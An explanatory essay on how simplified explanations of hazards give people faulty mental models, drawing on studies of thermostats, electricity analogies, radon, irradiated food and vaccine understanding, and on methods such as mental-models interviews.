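# How simplified explanations of hazards give people false mental models, and what this means for explaining AI risk

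## What a mental model is and when a simplified explanation misleads

A mental model is a person's working idea of how something operates, used to predict what it will do and what would change it. Jones, Ross and colleagues (2011), in *Mental models*, describe them as personal, internal representations that people use to reason and make decisions. People form mental models of household devices, their own bodies, the climate and computers, mostly without studying them. These models matter for public safety because scientists and officials often explain a hazard in a few sentences, and readers then use those sentences to answer questions the writer hadn't considered. Some of their answers are wrong, and often many people give the same wrong answer. Researchers have studied this problem for radiation, vaccines and climate change. It also arises when experts explain the risks of artificial intelligence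 (AI) to the public.

The home thermostat is a simple example. For *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (1986), the anthropologist Willett Kempton interviewed Michigan residents about how they heated their homes and found two rival ideas of what the dial does. Some people held what Kempton called the feedback theory, that the thermostat senses the room's temperature and turns the furnace on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. The furnace runs at one speed, so a higher setting keeps it running longer but does not warm the room any faster. Other people held the valve theory, that the dial controls how much heat the furnace puts out, as a tap controls water. One of them, a well-educated man Kempton calls Bill, compared the dial to the gas pedal of a car. If he felt cold, he might turn it up high to get a lot of hot air quickly, then turn it down after a while.

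An ordinary furnace does not heat a house faster when the thermostat is set higher. The air in Bill's house would reach 68 degrees at the same moment whether he set the dial to 68 or to 85. Yet the belief that a higher setting heats faster is common. Of the 12 people Kempton interviewed in depth, 2 held the full valve theory and at least 3 more held part of it. In a Welsh study of 38 new houses, 62 percent of the residents said that turning the thermostat up full would warm a cold house more quickly. From these figures and a small study of students, Kempton estimated that 25 to 50 percent of Americans used at least part of the theory. BC Hydro, a Canadian electricity utility, still put this belief first in a list of heating myths in 2021.

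People keep believing the valve theory because it usually works. They turn the dial up when the weather gets colder, and in many houses they are right to, because drafts chill some of the rooms. When they come in from the cold, they turn it up too far, but this does make them comfortable sooner, since the walls, the furniture and their clothes are still cold when the air reaches its normal temperature. They also expect a higher setting to burn more fuel, and it does, although the reason is that a warmer house loses more heat through its walls. On some equipment, the theory is roughly true. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (2019) traces it to old steam radiators, which did heat faster when someone opened the valve. *Smart Thermostats Plus Heat Pumps* (Peffer, Aczel and colleagues, 2024) describes new heat pumps that vary their output continuously, and backup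 heaters that can switch on when the target is far above the actual temperature. Someone who turns up the dial on one of these may well get more heat per minute.

The feedback theory, which heating engineers regard as simplified but essentially correct, can also mislead people. One woman told Kempton that her husband saw no point in turning the heat down at night. He reasoned that the furnace would have to warm the whole house again in the morning and would burn more fuel than if they had left the dial alone. He understood how the thermostat worked but didn't know that a cool house loses less heat overnight. Kempton concluded that converting everyone to the feedback theory might waste more energy than it saved, if it took away people's reason for turning the heat down at bedtime.

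A few terms carry over from furnaces to more serious matters. A *hazard explanation* is a statement for the public of how something causes harm, as distinct from a statement of how large the risk is. "Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the soil" begins a hazard explanation; the number of deaths it causes each year does not. *Simplification* means leaving out, merging or replacing by comparison some part of the mechanism that experts describe. Bill's gas pedal is a replacement by comparison. So is *anthropomorphic language*, wording that attributes human traits such as wanting or thinking to a machine, and here the thermostat is instructive, because Kempton's informants used such language for the more accurate theory: the thermostat "feels" that the room is too cold. A *misgeneralization* is a wrong answer that someone reaches by applying an explanation to a case it does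 not fit, as the husband did with the night setting. (AI researchers use the same word of AI systems; in risk communication the people who misgeneralize are readers.)

A *systematic error* is one that many people make in the same direction, so that an observer can predict it. The psychologist Michelene Chi (2013) gives an example in *Two Kinds and Four Sub-Types of Misconceived Knowledge, Ways to Change It*. About half the participants in her studies began with a "single-loop" model of blood circulation, in which the heart puts oxygen into the blood, pumps it around the body and gets it back. In fact the blood makes two loops, and it picks up oxygen in the one through the lungs. The parts of the single-loop model are consistent with one another, so students who hold it give consistently wrong answers to a variety of questions, and a researcher can predict their answers to new ones.

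### Ways a model can be faulty

A mental model can be correct but incomplete, as the husband's model of the furnace was. Chi describes learning in such cases as gap filling, where a teacher only has to supply what is missing because the learner has nothing to unlearn.

Other mental models are mostly right but contain one wrong belief, which matters when it changes what someone decides to do. Bostrom (1997), in *Risk Perceptions*, reports that some people think radon exposure comes mainly from industrial or mining waste, when for most people it comes from the soil under the house. Someone who believes this and lives nowhere near a mine would see little reason to test their basement. Single false beliefs like this can be fairly easy to correct. Chi (2008), in *Three Types of Conceptual Change*, reports that 12 eighth-grade students held a total of 31 stable false beliefs about the circulatory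 system, such as that all blood vessels have valves. When the text they read directly contradicted these beliefs, the students corrected 71 percent of them.

It is much harder to help someone who has put a thing in the wrong category. A child who thinks a whale is a fish will also conclude, without being told, that it breathes through gills. People assume that a thing has the properties of its category. This is normally a very efficient way to learn, but a wrong category leads to many related mistakes, and correcting them one at a time doesn't correct the category. Chi describes students who think that coldness flows out of ice into water. If a teacher tells them that ice contains no coldness, they may wonder what it contains instead, because they still think of heat and cold as substances. Among hazards, the nearest parallel in Bostrom's article is the habit of attributing global warming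 to "pollution" in general. Someone who believes this could reasonably expect almost any clean-air measure to help.

The valve theory seems closest to a category mistake. Kempton points out that a person with the feedback theory can reach the engineer's account by adding details. A person with the valve theory has to give up the valve and start again with an automatic switch. Three people told Kempton they had repeatedly tried and failed to talk a spouse out of the valve theory.

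The boundaries are not sharp. The single-loop model contains several wrong beliefs that support each other, so it falls somewhere between one wrong part and a wrong category. It also shows that a student can know many correct facts and still have the wrong model. Chi found 22 students with the single-loop model before teaching began, and four of them held between 25 and 35 correct beliefs about the circulation, enough to do well on a quiz.

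### Which omissions matter

Nobody can explain a mechanism to the public without simplifying it. Even the feedback theory leaves out drafts, cold walls and heat loss through the shell of the house, and Kempton doubted that most people would bother to learn a version that included them all. Incompleteness is therefore a minor fault in a hazard explanation unless the omissions change an answer that readers need.

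How much an explanation can leave out depends on what readers have to decide. People can set a thermostat without knowing about the parts behind the dial, but they need to know about heat loss to decide whether to turn the heat down at night. Kempton estimated that changes in how American households used their thermostats after the 1973 oil embargo saved about $5 billion a year. In *Public Perception, Understanding, and Values*, M. Granger Morgan (1997) draws a general rule from work at Carnegie Mellon University. Before writing about a hazard, a communicator should find out the minimum information people need for the choices they face and what they already believe, since they will interpret anything they read through those beliefs.

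Experts are badly placed to spot these omissions on their own. Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff observe in *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2023) that scientists learn to write for peers who share their assumptions, and so leave out things that other readers don't know. A medical scientist describing a vaccine's benefits takes it for granted that there are also risks, and that the benefits outweigh them across the population. A reader who doesn't assume this may feel betrayed on learning of a side effect. Supplying one missing fact can also cause problems if another is still missing. Bostrom warns that people who learn how severe a hazard is, but not how to control it, may worry more than they should.

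### Finding where an error came from

Suppose a health agency mails out a leaflet, and a survey afterwards finds that 40 percent of its readers give the same wrong answer to a question about the hazard. The leaflet may not be to blame, because the readers may have already held the false belief or picked it up somewhere else, as Morgan thinks happened with the belief that radon contaminates a house permanently.

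Bill's history shows how complicated this can get. He thought that someone had once or twice described to him how a thermostat works, but he had forgotten what they said. He could have drawn the valve theory from the taps, stove burners and pedals he used every day. Kempton notes that people live among far more valves than self-regulating devices. During the interview, while trying to explain why his parents' furnace went on and off during the night, Bill worked out that some thermostats must measure the temperature of the room. Seven months later he told Kempton that he had not had the feedback theory "until your questioning forced it upon me", and that he had probably gone back to his old way of using the dial.

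An explanation and an earlier belief can also combine into an error that neither contained. Young children who think the earth is flat and then hear that it is round may decide that it is round and flat like a pancake. Chi gives a similar case from the studies of blood circulation. A textbook sentence correctly says that the right side of the heart pumps blood to the lungs. Students with the single-loop model take this to mean that the blood delivers oxygen there, and add the sentence to their model without noticing any conflict. Arguing over whether the sentence or the earlier belief is to blame seems pointless, but one can still ask whether a different sentence would have prevented the mistake.

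Researchers can answer that, and separate the other possibilities, with a randomized comparison. They randomly assign people to read the leaflet, a version of it that restores the missing part, or a text about something else. Everyone then gets a *transfer question*, whose answer is not in the text and must be worked out from the explanation. Because assignment is random, old beliefs and outside news should be about equally common in every group. Suppose 40 percent of the leaflet's readers get the question wrong. If 40 percent of the people who read the unrelated text also get it wrong, the leaflet has added no errors on balance. If only 15 percent of them do, the leaflet accounts for the other 25 points. If readers of the fuller version also do better than the leaflet's readers, leaving out the missing part caused at least some of the added errors.

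Even when the totals are equal, the leaflet may have corrected some readers and misled others, so researchers would also like to know what each person believed beforehand. But asking can plant ideas. In the student study that Kempton drew on, researchers asked 43 students in Cambridge, Massachusetts, how they would set the thermostat to heat a cold house as quickly as possible. Between 24 and 46 percent said they would turn it past the temperature they wanted, depending on which similar situations the researchers had asked about first. Researchers could get around this problem by questioning only some of the people in each group in advance. Testing everyone again some weeks later would show whether the effect lasts, which in Bill's case it apparently did not. Without such a comparison, researchers can predict that an explanation will mislead people, but they can't tell whether it caused the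 false beliefs that readers hold afterwards.

Most of the evidence on hazard explanations is of other kinds, which can support narrower conclusions. A researcher can use a theory of how people reason, such as Chi's, to predict which mistakes an explanation will invite, but not to show that anyone makes them. Interviews can reveal beliefs that no expert would have thought to ask about, but not how common they are. One person told Morgan's team that radiation leaks out of nuclear plants and travels along power lines, and later studies found that few others thought so. Interviewers can also accidentally teach the people they are questioning. In the team's first radon interviews, which engineering students carried out, respondents soon began getting facts from the interviewers. A survey can show how common a belief is, provided respondents are not inferring the answers from the questions, but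 a single survey cannot show where the belief came from. Experiments can establish cause. *Evaluating Risk Communications* (Bostrom, Atman and colleagues, 1994) compared three brochures about indoor radon. Such a comparison can show which text leaves readers with fewer errors, at least among the people tested and over the period tested. The record of a public campaign shows what people did once an explanation was in wide use, but there is usually no comparable group who never saw it, and what people do is an uncertain guide to what they think. Kempton had two years of hourly thermostat readings from 26 New Jersey townhouses. In one of them, somebody seemed to adjust the dial at least once in every waking hour. A person with the valve theory might do this, but Kempton admitted that a couple who disagreed about the temperature might do the same.

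## Why people extend an explanation beyond its limits

When Bill compared his thermostat to a gas pedal, he may have been reasoning from the pedal, or he may only have been describing a belief he already held. The same is true of people who say that electricity "flows". In *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, Gentner and Gentner (1983) looked for a way to tell whether people reason with a comparison or only use it to describe what they believe. They argued that if people reason with comparisons, those who use different comparisons should get different problems wrong.

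### Reasoning from a comparison

Nobody can see electricity working, so teachers often explain it by comparison. In the most common comparison, electric current is water, a wire is a pipe, a battery is a pump or a raised reservoir, and a resistor (a component that impedes current) is a narrow stretch of pipe. In another, current is a crowd moving down a corridor and a resistor is a gate. Either comparison can teach the basic law that current equals voltage divided by resistance (I = V/R), because flow increases with a harder push and decreases with more obstruction.

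The comparisons lead to different predictions when a circuit has two batteries or two resistors. With one battery of voltage V and one resistor of resistance R, the current is V/R. Adding an identical battery end to end with the first (in series) doubles the voltage, which doubles the current to 2V/R. Adding it alongside the first (in parallel) leaves the current at V/R. A second identical resistor in series halves the current to V/2R. In parallel, it gives the current another route, and since each route carries V/R, the total doubles. Beginners usually expect more batteries to mean more current and more resistors to mean less, which is true only for the series circuits.

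Comparing electricity to water should help people understand parallel batteries, and comparing it to a crowd should help with parallel resistors. Stacking two reservoirs doubles the height of the water and so its pressure, while putting them side by side adds water without adding height. Someone who pictures this should see why parallel batteries don't increase the current. The same person may go wrong on parallel resistors, because they imagine the water meeting two obstacles where there used to be one. Picturing a crowd makes that problem easy, because two gates side by side let twice as many people through as one. But nothing in a crowd behaves much like a battery.

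Gentner and Gentner first tested people who already had a comparison in mind. They showed 36 high school and college students the four circuits and asked whether the current and voltage in each would be greater than, equal to or less than in the simple one. The students then reported how they had pictured electricity. Seven had consistently pictured flowing water and also understood how reservoirs behave, and eight had consistently pictured moving objects. The water group did better on batteries than on resistors, while the moving-objects group did better on resistors. Gentner and Gentner had predicted this pattern, but the evidence for it is weak. The two groups had only 15 people in total, and the result reported as statistically significant (F = 4.53) is slightly below the usual cut-off for a sample of that size (4.67). The students had also chosen their own comparisons, so the groups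 may have differed in other ways.

In a second study, they taught the comparisons to eighteen students who knew little about electronics. Each student read a one-page account of electricity as water driven by a pump, water from a reservoir, or a crowd of mice running through gates while a loudspeaker shouted encouragement. The table shows how often each group gave the answer listed on the left. All of these answers are correct, although the first is lenient because the current in that circuit is actually greater.

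| Answer | Mice (7 people) | Pump (6 people) | Reservoir (5 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel resistors: current is greater or the same | 93% | 58% | 70% |
| Parallel resistors: current is greater (marked on a scale) | 71% | 50% | 40% |
| Parallel resistors: voltage is the same | 86% | 42% | 50% |
| Parallel batteries: voltage is the same | 64% | 33% | 40% |
| Parallel batteries: voltage is the same (marked on a scale) | 86% | 33% | 20% |

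The mouse group did better on parallel resistors, as predicted, though the difference in the second row could easily be chance. The prediction that the reservoir group would do better on batteries failed, and on the scale the mouse group beat both other groups by a significant margin.

The likely reason is that the students didn't understand reservoirs. When Gentner and Gentner asked the reservoir group about water flow itself, only 35 percent of the answers were right. In later interviews, people said that water leaves its source strongly and weakens as it moves along the pipe, and they made the same mistake about electricity. So a writer who explains a hazard by comparing it to something familiar needs to know what readers believe about the familiar thing.

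The effect is clearer in one person's answers than in the group scores. This person pictured the current as water and predicted that parallel resistors would reduce it. When the experimenter suggested picturing a crowd instead, the person quickly worked out that two gates would let twice as many people through.

Gentner and Gentner propose that people who learn an analogy transfer the relations between things rather than their appearance, and most readily transfer relations that belong to a connected causal system. Someone who hears that an atom is like the solar system concludes that light things circle a heavy thing that attracts them, not that the nucleus is yellow and hot. This makes the resulting errors hard to spot, because they sound sensible. Someone who has learned to compare electricity to water won't say that wires are wet, but may say something plausible and false about obstacles.

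### Fitting new information to old beliefs

Children who picture a round earth as a pancake are reconciling what they have heard with what they already believe, and other children reconcile the two differently. For *Mental models of the earth* (1992), Vosniadou and Brewer asked elementary school children questions that their lessons had probably not answered, such as where you would end up if you walked in a straight line for many days. Some children answered as if the earth were a hollow ball with people living on flat ground inside it, and others seemed to picture a flattened ball. According to Vosniadou and Brewer, children accept the ordinary sphere only after they rethink the assumptions behind their first model.

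Other researchers doubt that children hold such models firmly. The study *Is the world round or flat?* gave 59 children aged 6 to 8, and 33 adults, a full range of answers to choose from and a set of three-dimensional models. Even the youngest children preferred the scientific answers. Both findings could be right, because picking out a globe is easier than working out what follows from living on one. But some children who had never considered the matter may have improvised a hollow earth when an adult asked. Readers of a leaflet may improvise too. Their answers to open questions would then show what they are likely to conclude from the leaflet, which is useful to know, but not what they believed before they were asked.

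Chi's work on wrong categories, introduced in the previous section, offers a reason why some of these reconciliations are so hard to undo. *Commonsense Conceptions of Emergent Processes* (Chi, 2005) distinguishes direct processes from emergent ones. The circulation of the blood is direct because the heart pushes the blood and each part has its own job. The spread of dye through water is emergent because the visible pattern comes from a huge number of molecules that all behave alike and collide at random. Chi argues that people expect processes to be direct, and that many know of no other kind.

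A school textbook that Chi quotes explains the spread of dye by saying that molecules are always moving and colliding, and that they go from where there are more of them to where there are fewer. This is true of the overall result, but a reader who applies it to each molecule will conclude that only the dye moves, that it always moves toward the clear water, and that it stops once the color is even. The water molecules move too, every molecule can go in any direction, and the movement never stops. Dye spreads into the clear water because there are more dye molecules on the other side, so more cross over than cross back. The textbook already described the molecules, so more detail of the same sort would not have helped. It left out how their movements add up to the overall pattern.

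Some students fill gaps in an explanation by assuming that something acts on purpose. The final version of Chi's account, *Individualistic and collective causal knowledge structures for understanding sequential and emergent processes* (2023), quotes one who thought that ink particles leave a crowded area because "they want to even out". Others said that hot molecules "escape" from a cup of coffee, or that ants find food because the queen tells them where to go. Students tend to give such answers confidently, and when an interviewer rejects one, they readily offer another of the same type. Chi takes this as a sign that they are drawing on a single faulty picture of causes. The education researcher Andrea diSessa thinks instead that people assemble their answers on the spot from small ideas learned from experience, such as that things keep moving only while something pushes them. If diSessa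 is right, rewording a question should often change the error, whereas if Chi is right, the wording should matter less and the errors should resemble one another.

### Why people do not notice the limits

Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues (1988), in *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts*, found that medical students often kept using a rough comparison after they had learned something better. Teachers commonly compare blood vessels to household plumbing. In a rigid pipe with steady pressure, the main thing opposing the flow is resistance, which depends mostly on the pipe's width. In an artery, the flow is also opposed by the stretchiness of the walls and the inertia of the blood, which the heart has to speed up at every beat. The students knew that blood vessels stretch, and most had been taught the full account. Yet they explained the effect of stretching as a change in the vessel's width,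 and so treated it as a matter of resistance.

Another comparison led students to reverse cause and effect. Heart failure makes the heart enlarge, and the fault lies in how the heart muscle is activated. Students likened the failing heart to an overstretched balloon and concluded that it fails because it has become too large. Some physicians and textbooks made the same mistake. Single words sometimes misled students too. Between heartbeats, the elastic walls of the arteries actively push the blood along, but instructors often call this interval "run-off" or "drainage", and students tended to think of the arteries as passive during it.

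Spiro and colleagues describe eight ways in which an analogy can mislead, but they give no counts. Their examples came from open-ended questioning in studies of other topics, with no comparison group that had never met the analogy. Students had also come up with some of the analogies themselves. The paper therefore documents errors that closely fit an analogy, but doesn't show how many of them the teaching caused. Most discouragingly, even when a teacher or textbook pointed out where an analogy failed, students tended eventually to remember the analogy and forget the correction.

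People also have trouble noticing what they don't know. In studies published in 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood how everyday things work. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how participants rated their understanding of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell. They had overestimated themselves more on mechanisms than on national capitals, the plots of films or procedures like cooking pasta. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, one possible cause is that people mistake knowing how to use a device for knowing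 how its parts work.

This could explain why readers rarely ask what a short explanation has left out. They can repeat it, and it seems to account for what they have seen. But the studies measured how people rated themselves, not whether those who overrated themselves later misapplied what they knew.

In three experiments with 831 people in all, *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) found that trying to explain one thing also lowered people's ratings of how well they understood unrelated things. After struggling to explain a zipper, people said they knew less about how snow forms. This casts some doubt on most researchers' assumption that ratings fall because people discover particular gaps in their knowledge of the thing they tried to explain. The attempt seems to lower people's confidence in general. If so, asking readers to explain a hazard in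 their own words might make them more cautious without showing them which step they are missing.

### The case for a short explanation

Several researchers think simplified explanations can still be useful and don't necessarily need to be longer. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, concedes that ordinary people's understanding is coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent. But he argues that scientists may not be so different, and that science works anyway because they have learned to rely on what other people understand. Gray and Holyoak (2021) defend imperfect analogies in teaching, such as comparing a cell to a restaurant kitchen. Kitchens don't reproduce by splitting in two, but the comparison still brings out the most important relations, and a teacher who recognizes its shortcomings can use it effectively.

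The most developed case comes from fuzzy-trace theory, which the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd began to work out in the 1980s and 1990s. According to the theory, people who read or hear something form two memories of it at once. The verbatim memory holds the exact words and numbers and fades quickly, while the gist memory holds the meaning the person took from them and lasts much longer. The two form separately, so the gist is not a summary of the details people remember. When people make a decision, they prefer to use the simplest gist that is enough for it, and they rely on gist more as they grow up and gain expertise.

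Suppose an operation carries a 2 percent risk of stroke, and one patient remembers the risk as zero and another as 10 percent. The second patient's number is less accurate, but that patient understands that the operation could go badly wrong, and is better prepared to decide about it. On this view, counting the facts readers retain is a poor way to judge an explanation. A writer should work out the essential meaning an expert would take from the evidence and make sure that readers understand it. Extra detail might even hurt, if it keeps readers from seeing that meaning.

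There is good experimental evidence that people can reason well without remembering details. In *Do Children Have to Remember to Reason?* (1984), Brainerd and Johannes Kingma gave children problems such as working out which of two sticks is longer after comparing each with a third. Whether the children remembered the earlier comparisons had little to do with whether they answered correctly. Reyna and Britain Mills tested the theory on real decisions in *Theoretically Motivated Interventions for Reducing Sexual Risk Taking in Adolescence* (2014). They randomly assigned 734 teenagers to a standard course on avoiding pregnancy and infection, a version that emphasized gist, or an unrelated course. Of the 26 outcomes measured, the gist version improved 17 and the standard version 12, and some benefits remained a year later.

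The trial provides stronger evidence than anything Spiro and colleagues offer, and it concerns what people do about a risk. But it tested whether emphasizing the gist helps in a full course, not whether a few sentences are enough. It also wasn't designed to test whether the teenagers could work out how an infection would behave in a situation the course hadn't covered.

### Where the accounts disagree

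A short text might say that radon seeps into houses from the soil, that it can cause lung cancer, and that a contractor can fix the problem. According to fuzzy-trace theory, readers who conclude "my house might be dangerous, and I can do something about it" will be inclined to test for radon, and a paragraph on radioactive decay would add little. Researchers who study mental models would expect many of these readers to answer wrongly if asked whether the furniture stays contaminated after the repair. Both predictions could be right, because a person can make a good decision with a poor mental model.

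The conflict matters when a decision depends on the missing part. A homeowner who thinks that radon contaminates a house permanently may see no point in testing. A defender of fuzzy-trace theory could reply that this homeowner has taken away the wrong gist. That seems fair, but then a writer can't tell whether a text conveys the right gist without finding out what readers infer from it, which requires the kind of questions that mental models researchers ask.

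The accounts also differ on whether it helps to warn readers where a comparison fails. Gentner and Gentner suppose that people check each relation they carry over against what they know about the new subject, so a warning should help. Spiro and colleagues expect people to remember the comparison longer than the warning. Fuzzy-trace theory could explain why, if readers store the comparison as gist and the warning only as exact words, which they forget sooner. A warning might therefore help on a test given right after reading but not on the same test a month later.

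A writer could also add a second comparison to correct the first, as Spiro and colleagues recommend. In their example, teachers often compare the tiny structures that pull on a muscle fiber to a crew of rowers. This wrongly suggests that the structures all pull at the same time and that nothing stops the fiber from stretching, so Spiro and colleagues add further images, including a woven finger trap that tightens as it lengthens. Fuzzy-trace theory gives a reason to doubt that most readers would remember so many images without confusing them. Spiro and colleagues reported that the method worked well in informal use, but they had not finished any formal test of it when the paper appeared.

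### Six simplifications and the errors they invite

These researchers' accounts suggest six kinds of simplification worth checking for when writing about hazards, though none of the researchers drew up such a list. The errors attributed to each kind are predictions, and the evidence for them varies.

1. *A borrowed category.* The writer says that a hazard is like some familiar thing, or is a kind of it. Readers will expect it to have the same causes and respond to the same remedies. The electricity studies give this prediction some experimental support, from small samples.

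2. *A missing time scale.* The writer says that one thing causes another but not how long it takes. People who think of processes as direct will expect the effect to come promptly and to end when the cause ends. Someone who has lived with radon for a year and feels well may decide that the house is safe, although lung cancer usually takes many years to develop.

3. *A missing rate or accumulation.* The writer doesn't separate how fast something is being added from how much has built up. The people Gentner and Gentner interviewed merged pressure, speed and flow into a single "strength", and readers may merge these two quantities in the same way. They will then expect the total to fall as soon as the additions slow down. A government that halves its annual deficit is still adding to its debt. Comparisons of the atmosphere to a bathtub are an attempt to prevent this error about carbon dioxide.

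4. *A missing condition.* The writer states something that holds only in certain circumstances and leaves the circumstances out. "More batteries give more current" is true of batteries in series. Readers will apply it to parallel ones too, as beginners in electronics do without any prompting.

5. *A goal attributed to a process.* The writer says that a process wants or tries to do something. Readers will expect it to head straight for the goal and stop on arrival. Many students, even in college, believe that chemical reactions stop at equilibrium, when they actually continue in both directions at equal rates. That is the error one would expect from someone who thought the molecules were trying to reach a balance, but the interviews do not show that talk of goals caused it.

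6. *One vivid example standing for a class.* The writer describes a single memorable case. Readers will assume that other cases share its features, and may fail to recognize those that don't. The medical students knew skeletal muscle best, and skeletal muscle always works at full activation. Many of them assumed that the heart does too, and so overlooked the actual cause of heart failure.

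## What interviews and surveys found about radiation, vaccines and climate change

To find out which of these errors people make, researchers have to ask them without giving away the answers. Morgan, Fischhoff, Bostrom and others at Carnegie Mellon University developed a method for doing this in the early 1990s, and radon was one of the first hazards they studied. Researchers have since used the method to study beliefs about vaccines, climate change, floods, paint stripper and nuclear power sources in space.

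### The Carnegie Mellon method

Researchers first read the scientific literature and consult specialists, then draw an *expert model*, a diagram of the factors that produce and control the risk. An arrow joins two factors if knowing one helps to predict the other. Downs, Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff (2008) drew one with experts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for their study of childhood vaccination, *Parents' vaccination comprehension and decisions*. One arrow runs from vaccination to the child's immunity, and another runs from there to herd immunity, the protection a community gets when so many people are immune that a disease can't spread easily. The diagram also includes worries that the evidence doesn't support, because parents were likely to raise them.

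The next step is the *mental models interviews*, which draw out what people believe without telling them anything new. The interviewer opens with a vague prompt like "Tell me about radon", then repeats back what the person has said and asks for more. The interviewer asks about exposure, effects and remedies only after the person has run out of things to say. The engineering students who conducted the first radon interviews revealed too much information, so Morgan's team hired a public health nurse and trained the nurse not to reveal any.

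*Assessing what to address in science communication* (Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom, 2013) uses a study of smart meters to show why the order of interview questions matters. Utilities install these meters to track a home's electricity use over short intervals and charge more at busy times. When interviewers asked only what people had heard about the meters, they spoke well of them but mistakenly expected to learn how much power each appliance was using and how to save some. A more specific opening question would have revealed what the meters were for, and the interviewers would never have discovered the mistake. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom also advise against using group discussions to find out what people believe, because people tend to keep quiet about beliefs that the rest of the group doesn't share.

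Two people then independently code each transcript by matching what the interviewee said to the factors and arrows in the expert model. Arrows that hardly anyone mentions indicate gaps in public understanding, and statements that don't fit the model may be mistakes or concerns the experts hadn't thought of. Coding takes a lot of judgment. The two coders in the vaccination study agreed exactly on 67.5 percent of their final codes, compared with the 5.8 percent expected by chance, but by then each had learned how many codes the other had given each sentence.

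This work takes so much labor that researchers stop when they no longer hear anything new. Morgan reports that new ideas become rare after about 20 interviews, and Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom think 10 to 15 are often enough to catch the most common beliefs. New ideas become rare because most of the common ones come up early, and each of those left is unlikely to come up in any given interview. If a fraction *p* of the audience holds a belief and everyone who holds it mentions it, the chance that at least one of *n* interviewees mentions it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A belief held by 30 percent of people therefore has a 97 percent chance of coming up within 10 interviews. For a belief held by 10 percent, the chance is 79 percent within 15 interviews and 88 percent within 20. For one held by 1 percent, it is only 18 percent within 20.

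Downs and colleagues repeat a rule of thumb that 15 interviews will reveal any belief held by a tenth of the population. But 15 interviews would miss about one in five such beliefs, even if the interviewees resembled the audience. If they don't, more beliefs may be missed. Interviews with 20 neighbors, for example, may stop turning up new ideas long before interviews with people from across the country would.

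If 6 people out of 20 mention a belief, the true share could be from about 12 to 54 percent. For a better estimate, researchers turn the beliefs they have heard into a *confirmatory questionnaire*, a structured survey that they give to a larger sample. It usually asks people to mark statements as true or false, often with "probably" and "don't know" as further options. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom prefer this format to multiple choice because it offers fewer clues to the right answer, though they warn that people who see a false statement repeatedly may later remember it as true. When Morgan's group surveyed people about the fields around power lines, they found it hard to write questions in everyday language that every physicist would answer the same way.

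### Radon and irradiated food

Morgan reports that about a third of Americans in the 1990s believed that radon contaminates a house permanently and that nothing can be done about it. He considers this a plausible conclusion, because they had heard that some radioactive materials last a very long time and that pesticides can linger for years, and nobody had told them that radon was different. The belief makes testing seem pointless. It could also make a high reading unwelcome, because the homeowner would have to decide whether to tell the next buyer.

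The half-life of a radioactive substance is the time it takes for half its atoms to decay. For radon-222, the main form found in houses, it is 3.8 days. If radon stopped entering a sealed house, half would be left after 3.8 days, a quarter after 7.6 days, and about 0.4 percent after 30 days. In a real house it disappears much sooner, because the air leaks out.

Each radon atom decays into a series of radioactive atoms, which do most of the harm when people breathe them in. They are polonium-218 (half-life 3 minutes), lead-214 (27 minutes), bismuth-214 (20 minutes) and polonium-214 (less than a thousandth of a second). Five hours after the radon has gone, these atoms give off less than 1 percent of the radiation they did at the start.

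The next atom in the series, lead-210, has a half-life of about 22 years, so some radioactivity does stay in the house for decades. Atoms with a longer half-life decay less often, and 22 years is about 2,100 times radon's half-life of 3.8 days, so the lead-210 left by a given batch of radon is only about 1/2,100 as radioactive as the batch was. But lead-210 accumulates. If the radon level stayed the same for 20 years and no lead-210 left the house, the lead would end up nearly half as radioactive as the radon in the air.

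In practice, much of the lead leaves the house with the air and dust. Most of the rest sticks to walls, furniture and glass, where people don't breathe it in. These traces add very little to the risk of living there. Physicists have used the traces in old glass to estimate how much radon a house contained decades earlier.

People who believe in permanent contamination are therefore wrong about what they need to know, because the air becomes much safer soon after the repair. But a leaflet saying that radon leaves nothing radioactive behind would also be wrong. Morgan's own short explanation, that the decay products of radon "have very short half-lives", leaves out lead-210. This omission seems harmless, since knowing about lead-210 wouldn't change what a homeowner should do.

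Some people similarly believe that irradiated food is radioactive. Food companies kill bacteria and insects by passing gamma rays, X-rays or electron beams through the food, at energies too low to make it radioactive. For *Consumer Perception of Irradiated Food Products in the Abai Region of Kazakhstan*, Orynbekov, Kalibekkyzy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 420 adults in markets and other public places. A third (33.3 percent) said the statement "Irradiated food becomes radioactive" was true, 19.3 percent said it was false, and 47.4 percent didn't know. Some expected too much of the treatment, with 27.4 percent believing that irradiated food could never be contaminated again.

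The Soviet Union set off 459 nuclear explosions in this region between 1949 and 1989, but that history may not fully explain the fear. Orynbekov and colleagues also cite a 1995 survey in the United States in which more than 30 percent of consumers thought that irradiated food was radioactive. Many of the Kazakhstani respondents may also have been guessing, since 31 percent had never heard of food irradiation and had little besides the term itself on which to base an answer.

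People who hold these beliefs about radon and food think of radiation as a substance that gets into things and stays there, much as Chi's students thought of cold. Radon is a substance, so their mistake is about how long it lasts, whereas irradiation leaves nothing radioactive in the food at all. Explaining half-lives should therefore help a homeowner worried about radon, but it might well confirm a shopper's fears about irradiated food, because the shopper would think the food needs time to become safe.

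### What vaccines do and whom they protect

Downs and colleagues interviewed 30 parents of toddlers by telephone in Kansas City, Philadelphia and Eugene, Oregon. All but one of the children had received every recommended dose of the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). The researchers asked how vaccines work in the body and what happens once many people have had one. A statistical procedure sorted the parents into two groups based on their answers. The 16 parents in the "naive" group usually said that a vaccine prevents a disease and little more. One father said that vaccines get into the body and stop bacteria from hurting the child. The other 14 parents said more about immunity, and one described how the body learns to fight a dead or weakened form of the virus.

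None of the 30 parents used the term "herd immunity", and nobody in the naive group mentioned the idea. Few in the other group explained that a disease spreads less easily when most people are immune. That group more often talked about wiping a disease out, as happened with smallpox.

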